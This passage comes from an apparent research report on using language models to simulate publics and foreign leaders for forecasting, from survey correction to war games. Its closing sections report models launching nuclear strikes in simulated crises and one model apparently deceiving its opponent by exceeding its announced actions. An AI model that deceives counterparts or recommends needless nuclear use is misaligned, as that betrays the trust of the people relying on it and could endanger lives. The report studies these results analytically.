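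Park and colleagues also ran five experiments in which participants saw different versions of a situation. Simulations given demographic details exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those given the interview and survey answers by 4.9. Despite unusually rich data, the simulations remained weak at reproducing choices and responses to a change, which are closer than opinions to what an analyst needs to know about a leader. The participants were all American adults interviewed in English, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work elsewhere.

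### Correcting the total with a small human sample

An analyst can also leave the model alone and correct its results. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a way of doing this with a pilot sample, a small group of real people who answer the question. The model simulates the pilot's members as well as a much larger population, and the corrected estimate is

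λ × simulated average + (pilot's real average − λ × pilot's simulated average).

The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the simulation, to 1, which uses it fully.

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people, and 60 per cent of them support a policy. In a pilot of 100 real people, 44 support it, but the model predicted that 59 would. The model therefore overestimates support by 15 points, and with λ = 1 the corrected estimate is 60 − 15 = 45 per cent.

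To find the uncertainty, we need to know how often the model was wrong about individuals. Say it counted 25 opponents as supporters and 10 supporters as opponents. The variance of the estimate is

λ² × variance of simulated answers ÷ 10,000 + variance of (real − λ × simulated answers) ÷ 100.

The first term is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the pilot.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
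|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone (λ = 0) | 44% | ±9.7 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 45% | ±11.3 points |
| Partial correction (λ = 0.33) | 44% | ±9.2 points |

Simulating a million people instead of 10,000 would barely change these margins of error, but expanding the pilot from 100 people to 400 would halve them. Full correction is less precise than using the pilot alone, because the model's errors about individuals add noise. With the best weight on the simulation, the 100 real people are about as informative as 112 would be without it.

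The real results were similar. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 Americans' answers to each of three questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the average error of the four simulation methods ranged from 35 to 86 per cent of the true value. Correction with a well-chosen λ reduced it to between 3 and 5 per cent. But the best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, and the simulation never added more than the equivalent of 14 people to a pilot of 100, so the accuracy of the corrected estimates came almost entirely from the human answers.

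A correction that works for the whole population can also make the results less accurate for part of it. In the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for men but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. Because the correction adjusts only the total, the simulated people still give the same biased answers to follow-up questions.

This may explain why researchers disagree about how best to use a pilot. With 1,000 human answers to use, Krsteski and colleagues got the most accurate average by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. *Beyond the Mean*, which used a survey on COVID-19 misinformation, also scored how well simulations reproduced individuals and the relationships between answers. Fine-tuning on the pilot did best on nearly all of the paper's measures.

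### When nobody can survey the target

No outside analyst can draw a random sample of 100 North Koreans or interview each of the country's leaders for two hours. That rules out value personas, interview agents and pilot corrections in the forms described above. The remaining remedies, which are different prompts, local languages and training on other countries' surveys, need no data from the target, but they helped less, or helped mostly by teaching the model how people in general answer surveys. Without a pilot, the analyst also can't tell whether a simulated 60 per cent should be 45 or 75.

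Even closed societies leave evidence. Emigrants give interviews, leaders make speeches, retired officials write memoirs, and archives sometimes open. This material could supply some of the beliefs that a persona prompt otherwise leaves to the model's defaults.

In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on public figures, many from film, music and sport. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's older interviews and had it answer questions from newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated from 1 to 5 how closely GPT-4.1's answers matched what 100 of these people had said. The average was 2.21 when the model had only the person's name, 2.17 with a Wikipedia profile and 2.61 with 100 relevant exchanges from past interviews. With 1,000 past exchanges, the share of answers that contradicted known facts about the person fell from 20 to 12 per cent.

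People's own words were therefore more useful than a biography, which is encouraging for anyone with a good collection of a leader's interviews. But each of the 100 people had left more than 1,000 recorded exchanges, and an average of 2.61 is still below the scale's mark for moderate overlap. The test also concerned what people say in public, and a leader may make public statements to mislead an adversary.

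The European Parliament study comes closer to testing whether speeches help predict decisions. The speeches seem to have added little, because accuracy barely fell when Kreutner and colleagues replaced them with invented ones that argued the opposite side. Volunteers checked one invented speech for each of the 47 proposals and judged that 43 did take the opposite side, so poorly written substitutes can't explain the result.

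Emigrants raise a different problem, because they may differ from the people who stay. Yao and colleagues did not study emigrants, but they found that a single demographic group was a worse guide to its community's values than a random subset of members. On one measure, groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the cultures differed from one another (0.354). Participants' own values also differed from the values they attributed to their community. An emigrant's account of what people at home think also attributes values to others, and it may be out of date. Emigrants who worked in government can still supply facts that no survey would, such as who briefs the leader and what happens to officials who bring bad news.

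Memoirs and archives can show how a leadership reasoned in private, but they often appear too late for the decision at hand.

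## Does matching a public's opinions help predict what its leaders will do?

When analysts can't see how a leadership reasons in private, they may simulate the public it governs instead. To predict the government's behaviour from that simulation, they have to infer how people will respond to a change from what they think now, and then generalise from the public to the few people who decide. The first inference has done badly in its most direct test. The second has better support, but mostly for elites whom researchers can survey.

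### From opinions to responses

*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested the first inference with a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experimenters had randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and could work to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. They had three small models that are now old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) respond as each participant.

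They scored the models on descriptive fit, which is how closely simulated answers match real ones, and on how accurately the models reproduced each intervention's effect:

effect = average answer with the intervention − average answer without it

effect error = |simulated effect − real effect|.

A made-up example shows how far the two scores can diverge.

| | Without the intervention | With it | Effect |
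|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Model A | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | +10 |

Model A's estimates are 20 points too low both before and after an event, so it still measures the change in opinion correctly. Model B matches the public's opinions perfectly before the event but then exaggerates the reaction fivefold.

On attitudes, the real models were more like Model B. Their country averages for belief and policy support were off by less than 9 points, but they generally exaggerated how much the interventions changed those attitudes. Across all three outcomes, each model's estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with 4.3 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to responses from people who had received each intervention, which an analyst forecasting a new event would not have. The human results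 are also noisy. With about 80 people per group in an average country, and answers with a standard deviation of 30 points, even a perfect forecast would miss the measured effect by nearly 4 points on average. This noise could explain most of the regression's error but not most of the models'.

Matching people's answers more closely did not guarantee better predictions of change. When Li and Ji showed GPT the real answers of six similar participants, the correlation between its ranking of countries and the real one rose from about 0.39 to 0.65. But the same technique raised Claude's error in predicting effects on tree planting from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another technique, in which the model first reasoned about a person's values and sense of obligation, reduced errors in predicted effects by 34 to 43 per cent.

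Li and Ji repeated part of the analysis on two more experiments, one testing six defences against climate disinformation in 12 countries and the other testing two messages about scientific consensus in 27. In all three datasets, effect errors varied far more from country to country than descriptive errors did. Some of this variation may be noise, since all the interventions in a country share one control group.

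### Why the models tied action to opinion

People who believe in climate change are only slightly more likely to work to get trees planted. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT's simulation and 0.75 when GPT reasoned about values first. Li and Ji suggest that the simulated correlations are higher because of how people write. Texts tend to present actions as following from reasons, and seldom record the many times someone held a belief and didn't act on it. Training a model to predict text then reinforces the link between belief and action.

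The explanation is plausible, but Li and Ji did not examine the models' internal workings. The link also can't be the only source of error, because the reasoning prompt that strengthened it most also cut GPT's error in predicting effects on tree planting from 14.5 to 8.7 points. When GPT was told that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes do, its estimate improved slightly for one intervention, barely changed for another, and went from a small overestimate to a larger underestimate for a third.

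GPT's accuracy also depended on the type of intervention. It overestimated the effect on belief by 10 points for exercises that ask people to imagine something, such as writing as their future selves, and by 3 points for appeals to group norms. An argument persuades mostly through its wording, which a model can read, while an imaginative exercise works through an experience that differs from person to person and is seldom described in text.

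### Well-described countries with badly predicted responses

Across the 62 countries, GPT's error in describing opinion was only weakly correlated with its error in predicting people's responses (0.11 to 0.22, depending on the outcome). The ten countries with the lowest descriptive error and the ten with the lowest effect error shared three countries (Chile, China and Portugal), and chance alone would give one or two. Noise in the measured effects probably weakens the correlation, but there was little reason to expect a strong one, because a model can learn a country's opinions from polls and journalism but has much less evidence of how far a particular event would change them. A good match with a country's surveys is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict how its people would react to sanctions.

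Evidence from the United States is more encouraging. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that the strong correlation mentioned earlier, between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects in 70 American survey experiments, also held for studies published after the model's training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. An analyst might reasonably use such a model to guess which of several messages would affect Americans most, but not to estimate how large any of the effects would be.

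Training models on experimental data may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data. For a country where nobody runs experiments, training on data from other countries would have to improve predictions for that country.

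### Gambling, sharing and bargaining

Economic games come closer than surveys to what leaders do, because players have to take risks and deal with opponents. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared lottery choices in four cities with those of two OpenAI models. The models knew each person's city, age, gender, education and income. From the choices, Song and colleagues estimated *r* in the formula

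U(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*) ÷ (1 − *r*),

where U is the value a person places on winning *x*. Someone with an *r* of 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a higher *r* means more aversion to risk.

| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka (taxi drivers) | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

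The gaps are large in practice. Given an even chance of winning 20 or 0.5, a person with Sydney's real *r* would accept about 7.3 for certain instead, while GPT-4o's simulated Sydney resident would accept 1.7. GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, but the surveys used different lotteries, and that alone may have produced the order. o1-mini was closer to the real values but got the order wrong. Prompts in Chinese moved both models further from the real values in Hong Kong and Nanjing. If a simulated leader were too cautious in the same way, its predictions would repeat the mistake of 1962, when the estimators thought the missiles were too risky for Moscow.

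González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, simulated six small societies that have left almost no writing of their own, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Machiguenga of Peru. A program searched the web for descriptions of each society and condensed them into a profile, and GPT-3.5 then played the ultimatum game as a member of that society. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, were more self-interested than the simulated Aché, who share their catch widely, which fits what anthropologists report.

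However, the simulated players rejected offers more often than real members of these societies. Rejecting a poor offer at one's own expense resembles a government's refusal to give in to pressure, so this error would matter to an analyst. The simulations also match anthropological findings only qualitatively. Researchers had published game results for five of the six societies, and these may have been in the model's training data or the search results. The profiles came mostly from outsiders' accounts, such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. González Bonorino and colleagues say the ideal test would be to simulate an unstudied group and then run the experiment in the field.

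In trust games, one player decides how much money to send to another, who may return some of it. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that models' choices resembled people's in the opening move of a single game but diverged more when the game was repeated. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports that people's trust differs between North America, Europe and Africa, and that trust collapsed in newer GPT models. A simulated leader could therefore become more or less trusting of an opponent when the developer updates the model, even if nothing has changed in the leader's country.

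The language of a negotiation can also change its outcome. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 items from an American marketplace in English and in Korean. They agreed in 52.5 per cent of the English negotiations and 77.3 per cent of the Korean ones. Buyers told to be "headstrong" reached a deal 34 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in Korean. These buyers' opening offers hardly differed between the languages, but sellers conceded more in Korean. The translated instructions may have been weaker. No Koreans took part, so nobody can say which language gave the more realistic result, and an analyst negotiating with a virtual minister would have the same difficulty.

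### How different are elites from the public?

Research on real people gives some support to the second inference, from a public to its leaders. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared elites with publics, using studies that had run the same experiment on both. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of Kertzer's 162 comparisons (12 per cent) showed a significant difference in how the two groups responded, after a correction for the number of tests.

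Kertzer also compared the answers of American foreign policy elites and the American public to 1,504 questions asked between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the gap in attitudes therefore seems to come from demographic differences rather than from elites' power.

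Guntermann and Lenz confirmed both results but doubted how much the experiments can show. Only 28 of the treatments clearly moved the public, and only 30 clearly moved elites. If a treatment affects nobody, the two groups will appear to respond alike. In 19 of the 30 cases where elites responded (63 per cent), their response differed significantly from the public's. That share is probably too high, because selecting treatments with significant effects on elites favours those where chance inflated the effect. The true figure could be well above Kertzer's 12 per cent and well below 63 per cent.

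A high correlation can also hide a constant gap. Support for three military operations might be 30, 40 and 50 per cent among the public, and 50, 60 and 70 per cent among the elite. The correlation is then perfect, but most of the elite supports the second operation while most of the public does not.

An analyst who tried to turn a simulated public into a simulated elite by giving it an elite's age, education and income would mostly get the same answers as before. Wang found that models base their answers on assumptions about the country and make almost no use of the individual's profile. Kertzer's adjustment worked because real people's opinions do vary with such details.

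Even a perfect simulation of public opinion would not show what leaders believe the public wants. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found that unelected elites such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists misjudge public opinion (abstract reproduced in Lewis 2024, *From on High*). These elites overestimate how far the public agrees with them, as the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* explains. This is close to mirror imaging, except that the elites are misreading their own compatriots. A ruler who makes this mistake may start a war expecting popular support that doesn't exist.

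### Selection, secrets and institutions

The elites in these studies are people researchers can recruit, and few of them resemble the inner circle of a closed state. Such a circle can strongly favour people who take risks that most of their compatriots would refuse. Demographic adjustment would not correct for this, because surveys don't usually measure ruthlessness or loyalty to a patron.

Holding office also changes what people know and what they stand to lose. Few people even within the Indian government knew of the plan to test nuclear weapons in 1998, so no poll of Indians could have revealed it. In five experiments in the United States, Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Politicians in highly competitive districts were especially willing, so people with similar inclinations may act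 differently because their positions differ.

A simulation could get every decision maker's opinion right and still predict the wrong decision, because the outcome also depends on how institutions turn those opinions into a decision. Suppose six of ten members of a ruling committee favour an attack. The country attacks under majority rule but not if the committee needs consensus. If the chairman decides alone, the other nine matter only as advisers, and an adviser who fears the chairman may leave out bad news.

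Simulating one leader also removes the main statistical advantage of simulating a public. Suppose half of a country supports a policy, and a model gets each person's view wrong 40 per cent of the time. Its mistakes about supporters and opponents cancel, so it correctly estimates support at 50 per cent. Applied to one leader, the same model is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Running it a thousand times shows what it tends to answer, but with only one leader, mistakes about different people can't cancel.

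### What can a leader's speeches reveal?

A well-documented leader may still be easier to model than a poorly documented public. Nobody can poll North Koreans freely, but their leader gives speeches and has a record of decisions. The analyst also needs to understand only one person and a few advisers, not millions. Kreutner and colleagues predicted votes in the European Parliament fairly well, and the public figures in *InterviewSim* became somewhat more recognisable when the model had their past interviews. But *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews simulations of legislatures and elections and notes that their results change with the wording of the prompt and drift towards progressive positions when the persona is removed.

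The larger problem is that leaders speak in order to influence people, including the analyst. How much a statement reveals depends on whether a leader with different intentions would have said the same thing. In Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(statement if the leader would fight) ÷ P(statement if the leader would not).

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a leader would fight over a province, and the leader then threatens war. If 90 per cent of leaders who would fight make such threats, and 80 per cent of bluffers do too, the threat raises the probability only to 22 per cent. Now suppose the leader calls up the reserves. If 60 per cent of leaders who would fight do this, but only 10 per cent of bluffers do because it is expensive, that evidence alone raises the probability from 20 to 60 per cent.

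Past decisions are therefore usually better evidence than speeches, although leaders can stage actions too. A collection of a leader's own words records far more speech than action. Operational code analysis has the same weakness because it counts the verbs in speeches.

If models tie a leader's actions to stated opinions as tightly as Li and Ji's models did for ordinary people, they will tend to predict that leaders will do what they say. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would not always be a fault. A model that predicted the BJP would carry out its 1998 manifesto would have come closer to the truth than the analysts who discounted it, but the same model might also have predicted restraint because Indian leaders gave assurances that they would do nothing hasty.

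## How do language models behave when they play foreign leaders in a crisis?

In a war game, a model chooses a government's actions while an opponent reacts, which is closer to a leader's situation than answering a questionnaire. Several teams have run such games with language models. Some of the simulated leaders were excessively cautious, while others used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. The rules, the instructions and the choice of model explain much of the difference.

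### A ChatGPT model as Russia

The most direct test took place in November 2025, when George Mason University's National Security Institute had a ChatGPT model play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", which probably means GPT-4 (released in 2023) or GPT-4o (2024).

The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by the Russian Northern Fleet, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. In each of the game's five turns, the attachés had half an hour to agree on a response by majority. The model received the same incomplete information and made a single Russian decision, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked these decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

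The institute's prompt described how Russia decides. It gave weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime, and the model had to consider their positions alongside national priorities and the risk of escalation. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1, and if diplomatic backlash grew, the foreign ministry's did. The prompt also imposed a penalty:

escalation penalty = (risk of NATO retaliation + Chinese disapproval + domestic instability) ÷ 3.

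Suppose, for illustration, that a public nuclear threat scores 0.8 out of 1 for NATO retaliation, 0.9 for Chinese disapproval and 0.1 for domestic instability. Its penalty is the average, 0.6. Secretly mapping undersea cables might score 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for a penalty of 0.1. If the model subtracts the penalty from the expected benefit, it will prefer the threat only if the threat's expected benefit is more than 0.5 higher than the mapping's.

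The model mostly chose deniable pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor and began deniable undersea operations. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged this mix of legal claims, economic leverage and deniable force, kept below the level of open conflict, to be realistic. The mix also divided the attachés, some of whom wanted to keep pressing while others feared losing the public argument.

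But the judges found the model too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, never had Putin contact another head of state directly, and never did anything out of proportion. One expert compared Russia's usual approach to a repeated game of chicken, which the model mostly didn't play. The experts also said that Russia's leaders often care more about avoiding humiliation than about material losses, and that they expect Western governments to prefer de-escalation. The model's Russia carried out every plan smoothly, without the poor logistics, corruption and distorted reports to superiors that hamper real Russian operations.

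The expectation about Western governments would have changed the penalty. A leader convinced that NATO will back down might put the risk of retaliation at 0.2 instead of 0.8, which lowers the penalty for a nuclear threat from 0.6 to 0.4. As with the Cuban estimate, the penalty depends heavily on what the leader thinks the other side will tolerate. The prompt didn't specify this, so the model had to assume it.

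The game cannot show that the model caused the caution, because nobody ran it without the penalty, which rewarded caution. Wolfe attributes the caution to both the penalty and the tendency of language models to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers. The prompt also contained no profile of Putin's habits or appetite for risk, and it omitted the GRU, the military intelligence service that plays a large part in Russian cyber and covert operations. The adjustable weights seem to have had little effect, since participants saw steady, step-by-step pressure whatever NATO did.

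The judges recognized the model's behavior as Russian, but that doesn't prove it was accurate either. Western analysts have written a lot about Russian pressure short of war, so a model can reproduce it from outsiders' descriptions, and judges who know the same literature will find it familiar. The model was weaker on details. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out.

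### Simulated advisers and 214 experts

The George Mason game had no human Russian team for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with people, although everyone in its game played Americans. In 48 teams, 214 national-security experts acted as advisers to the US president. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets many Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules of engagement, including whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan what to do next.

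GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2023 versions) and GPT-4o (2024) simulated teams of six in the same game. For each team, a single model wrote the whole discussion and then chose the team's actions. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is a lenient standard because there were only 48 human teams.

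The models still differed from the experts in consistent ways. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 was the most willing to fire at Chinese vessels, and became even more willing when told the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation.

Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that every member of a team was a "strict pacifist", or that every member was an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description significantly changed the actions that any of the models chose, nor did changing the players' ages, genders and professional backgrounds. If these models didn't play sociopaths differently from pacifists, they were unlikely to capture the subtler difference between a cautious and an ambitious Saddam Hussein.

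The simulated discussions help explain this. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The same flattening occurs in simulated populations. Longer discussions nevertheless led the models to choose more aggressive actions, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. An analyst could therefore make a simulated government more warlike just by letting its members talk for longer.

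Some accounts cite 107 experts, a figure from the conference version that Lamparth and colleagues published in 2024. That version covered 21 teams and only the two older models, and it found that extreme personalities had no effect.

### Personas in Snow Globe

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, have had a similar problem with personas. They use Snow Globe, In-Q-Tel's system for war games in which players can make any move they can describe. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a small model, Mistral 7B (2023), often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when this was out of character for its persona. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. The team also tried to give each player an assistant with its own personality, and was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved.

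For a game in April 2025 with six human players, the team switched to GPT-4o and offered ready-made assistants, including a Pacifist and an Aggressor. These did behave differently. For example, when a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it gave a detailed list of aggressive ones.

This looks better than what Lamparth and colleagues found with the same model, but the two tests measured different things. An assistant asked for military options will probably list some whatever its persona, whereas Lamparth and colleagues counted the actions a team finally chose. A model can take on a persona's tone and still make its usual decisions. Brennan and colleagues also give no counts to show how large the differences were.

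Snow Globe has also simulated historical foreign leaders, using personas drawn from public sources such as Wikipedia. Brennan and colleagues report that personas can significantly change the course of a game, but they did not test whether the changes made the simulated leaders act more like the real ones did.

### Advice that depends on the country named

Naming a country changes what models recommend. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with blanks for the countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the study with the company Scale AI. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must say whether that state should accept the border after all or quickly occupy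 the disputed area. Filling the blanks with different countries, such as China and Russia, India and Pakistan, or the United States and Mexico, produced 66,473 questions.

The team tested seven models, all from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The models often recommended less escalation and less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds) reports the same pattern for eight models, with France among the countries that received more escalatory advice. The eighth model was DeepSeek V3, also from 2024. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) places it among the more escalatory models, together with Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama.

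The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which countries' advice is unrealistic. The models also had to say how a country *should* respond, not predict its response or play its leaders. They may have learned from text in which the United States often uses force, or their safety training may discourage them from recommending force to countries that Western writers treat as threats. Part of the gap could also come from the pairings, because attacking Mexico differs from attacking Russia. An analyst should check whether the same bias appears in role-play. If it does, simulated Russian or Chinese leaders will hold back where simulated American leaders would not, and the analyst may mistake this for insight into Russia or China.

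In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) had six models choose actions for real governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus, all released in late 2025 or early 2026. The researchers compared them with students at American universities who had played the same governments in classroom exercises. In each round, a player chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

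In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the rate expected from choosing options at random. The drop may have occurred because the students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas models given the published prompt had to choose for both rounds in a single answer. Agreement was lowest in an exercise on the Arctic and highest in one about a wildfire in the United States.

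The American students were also guessing how China and Russia would act, so a model's low agreement with them does not show that it plays those countries badly. The models' explanations are more revealing. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round but justified their choices mainly by the need for stability and de-escalation, and seldom by a wish to weaken or outdo a rival. These results combine all the governments, so they don't show whether the simulated China and Russia reasoned more combatively than the rest.

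### Nuclear games between fictional states

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2 (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (2025) played the leaders of two opposing fictional nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

Each turn, the model first assessed the situation, then forecast the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each option a number, but the models saw only the descriptions. A tactical nuclear strike was assigned 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

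The models behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2's highest action in a typical game scored 175, which is nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, that score rose to 900 and it won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of the difference. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulates accidents raised an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder.

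No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a side that made a concession could expect to lose ground. The models did not see the numbers, but after every turn they saw who had gained and what each side had done. A real leader may have reasons to concede that such a game leaves out. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and a simulated Khrushchev that never concedes would not reproduce that decision.

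We can learn about the models from these games, but very little about any country. Payne gave the two sides' leaders personalities that resemble Kennedy's and Khrushchev's. President Alpha is young, intellectual and cautious. Premier Beta rose from humble origins and is cunning, dramatic and fond of risk. Every model played both leaders, and Payne reports that each kept its own style in both roles. Claude escalated steadily, Gemini was erratic, and GPT-5.2 held back until a deadline was near.

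The personas did affect what the models wrote. The profile of Premier Beta described the leader as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that role, called its reputation for unpredictability a tool. But as in Lamparth and colleagues' game, the persona influenced the choice of action less than an analyst would want.

Payne also found something like mirror imaging between the models. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels its actions went beyond its announcements in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2, which tended to do as it said, attributed this to Claude's "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks that Claude was deliberately deceiving GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.2 had projected its own habits onto Claude.

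The forecasts fit this reading. GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in games without a deadline, underestimated its opponents' next moves by an average of 43 points on the ladder. Gemini overestimated them by an average of 55, and Claude showed little bias either way. But GPT-5.2 mostly faced opponents more aggressive than itself, while Gemini often faced GPT-5.2. A model that expected every opponent to be average would make similar errors, so these errors do not prove projection.

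### Does the language of reasoning change the decision?

Several reports have claimed that models become less willing to use nuclear weapons when they think in Japanese. These reports are based on *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which tested nine models on 1 March 2026. Each model advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so a launch would win the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

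The table shows how often the models recommended a launch when Alpha was already far ahead and did not need one. Each figure comes from about 30 runs.

| Model | Released | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 79% | 85% |
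| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 100% | 87% |

When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched clearly less often in Japanese than in English. Claude Opus never launched in either language, Claude Haiku rarely did, and the remaining five models launched most of the time in both. When Alpha was about to lose, however, Opus launched 90 per cent of the time in English and 43 per cent in Japanese.

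Touchent varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately to find out which mattered. He instructed Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in one language or the other, in a scenario where Alpha was again far ahead.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Changing the language of the reasoning made a much bigger difference than changing the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to analyse the problem in English and in 37 per cent when told to do so in Japanese. Both conditions used the same description of the crisis, so a flaw in the translation cannot explain the gap. Without either instruction, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of English runs. The English instruction therefore raised the rate substantially, while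 the Japanese one barely changed it. This suggests that Japanese reasoning may have prevented an increase more than it created restraint.

When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often wrote about moral harm and the loss of millions of lives. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of the atomic bombings, for instance in a prefix that marks people and objects as survivors of the bomb. This is plausible, but the word "Hiroshima" appeared only once in 8,646 samples of reasoning. Reasoning in French also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was far ahead, even though France has nuclear weapons of its own.

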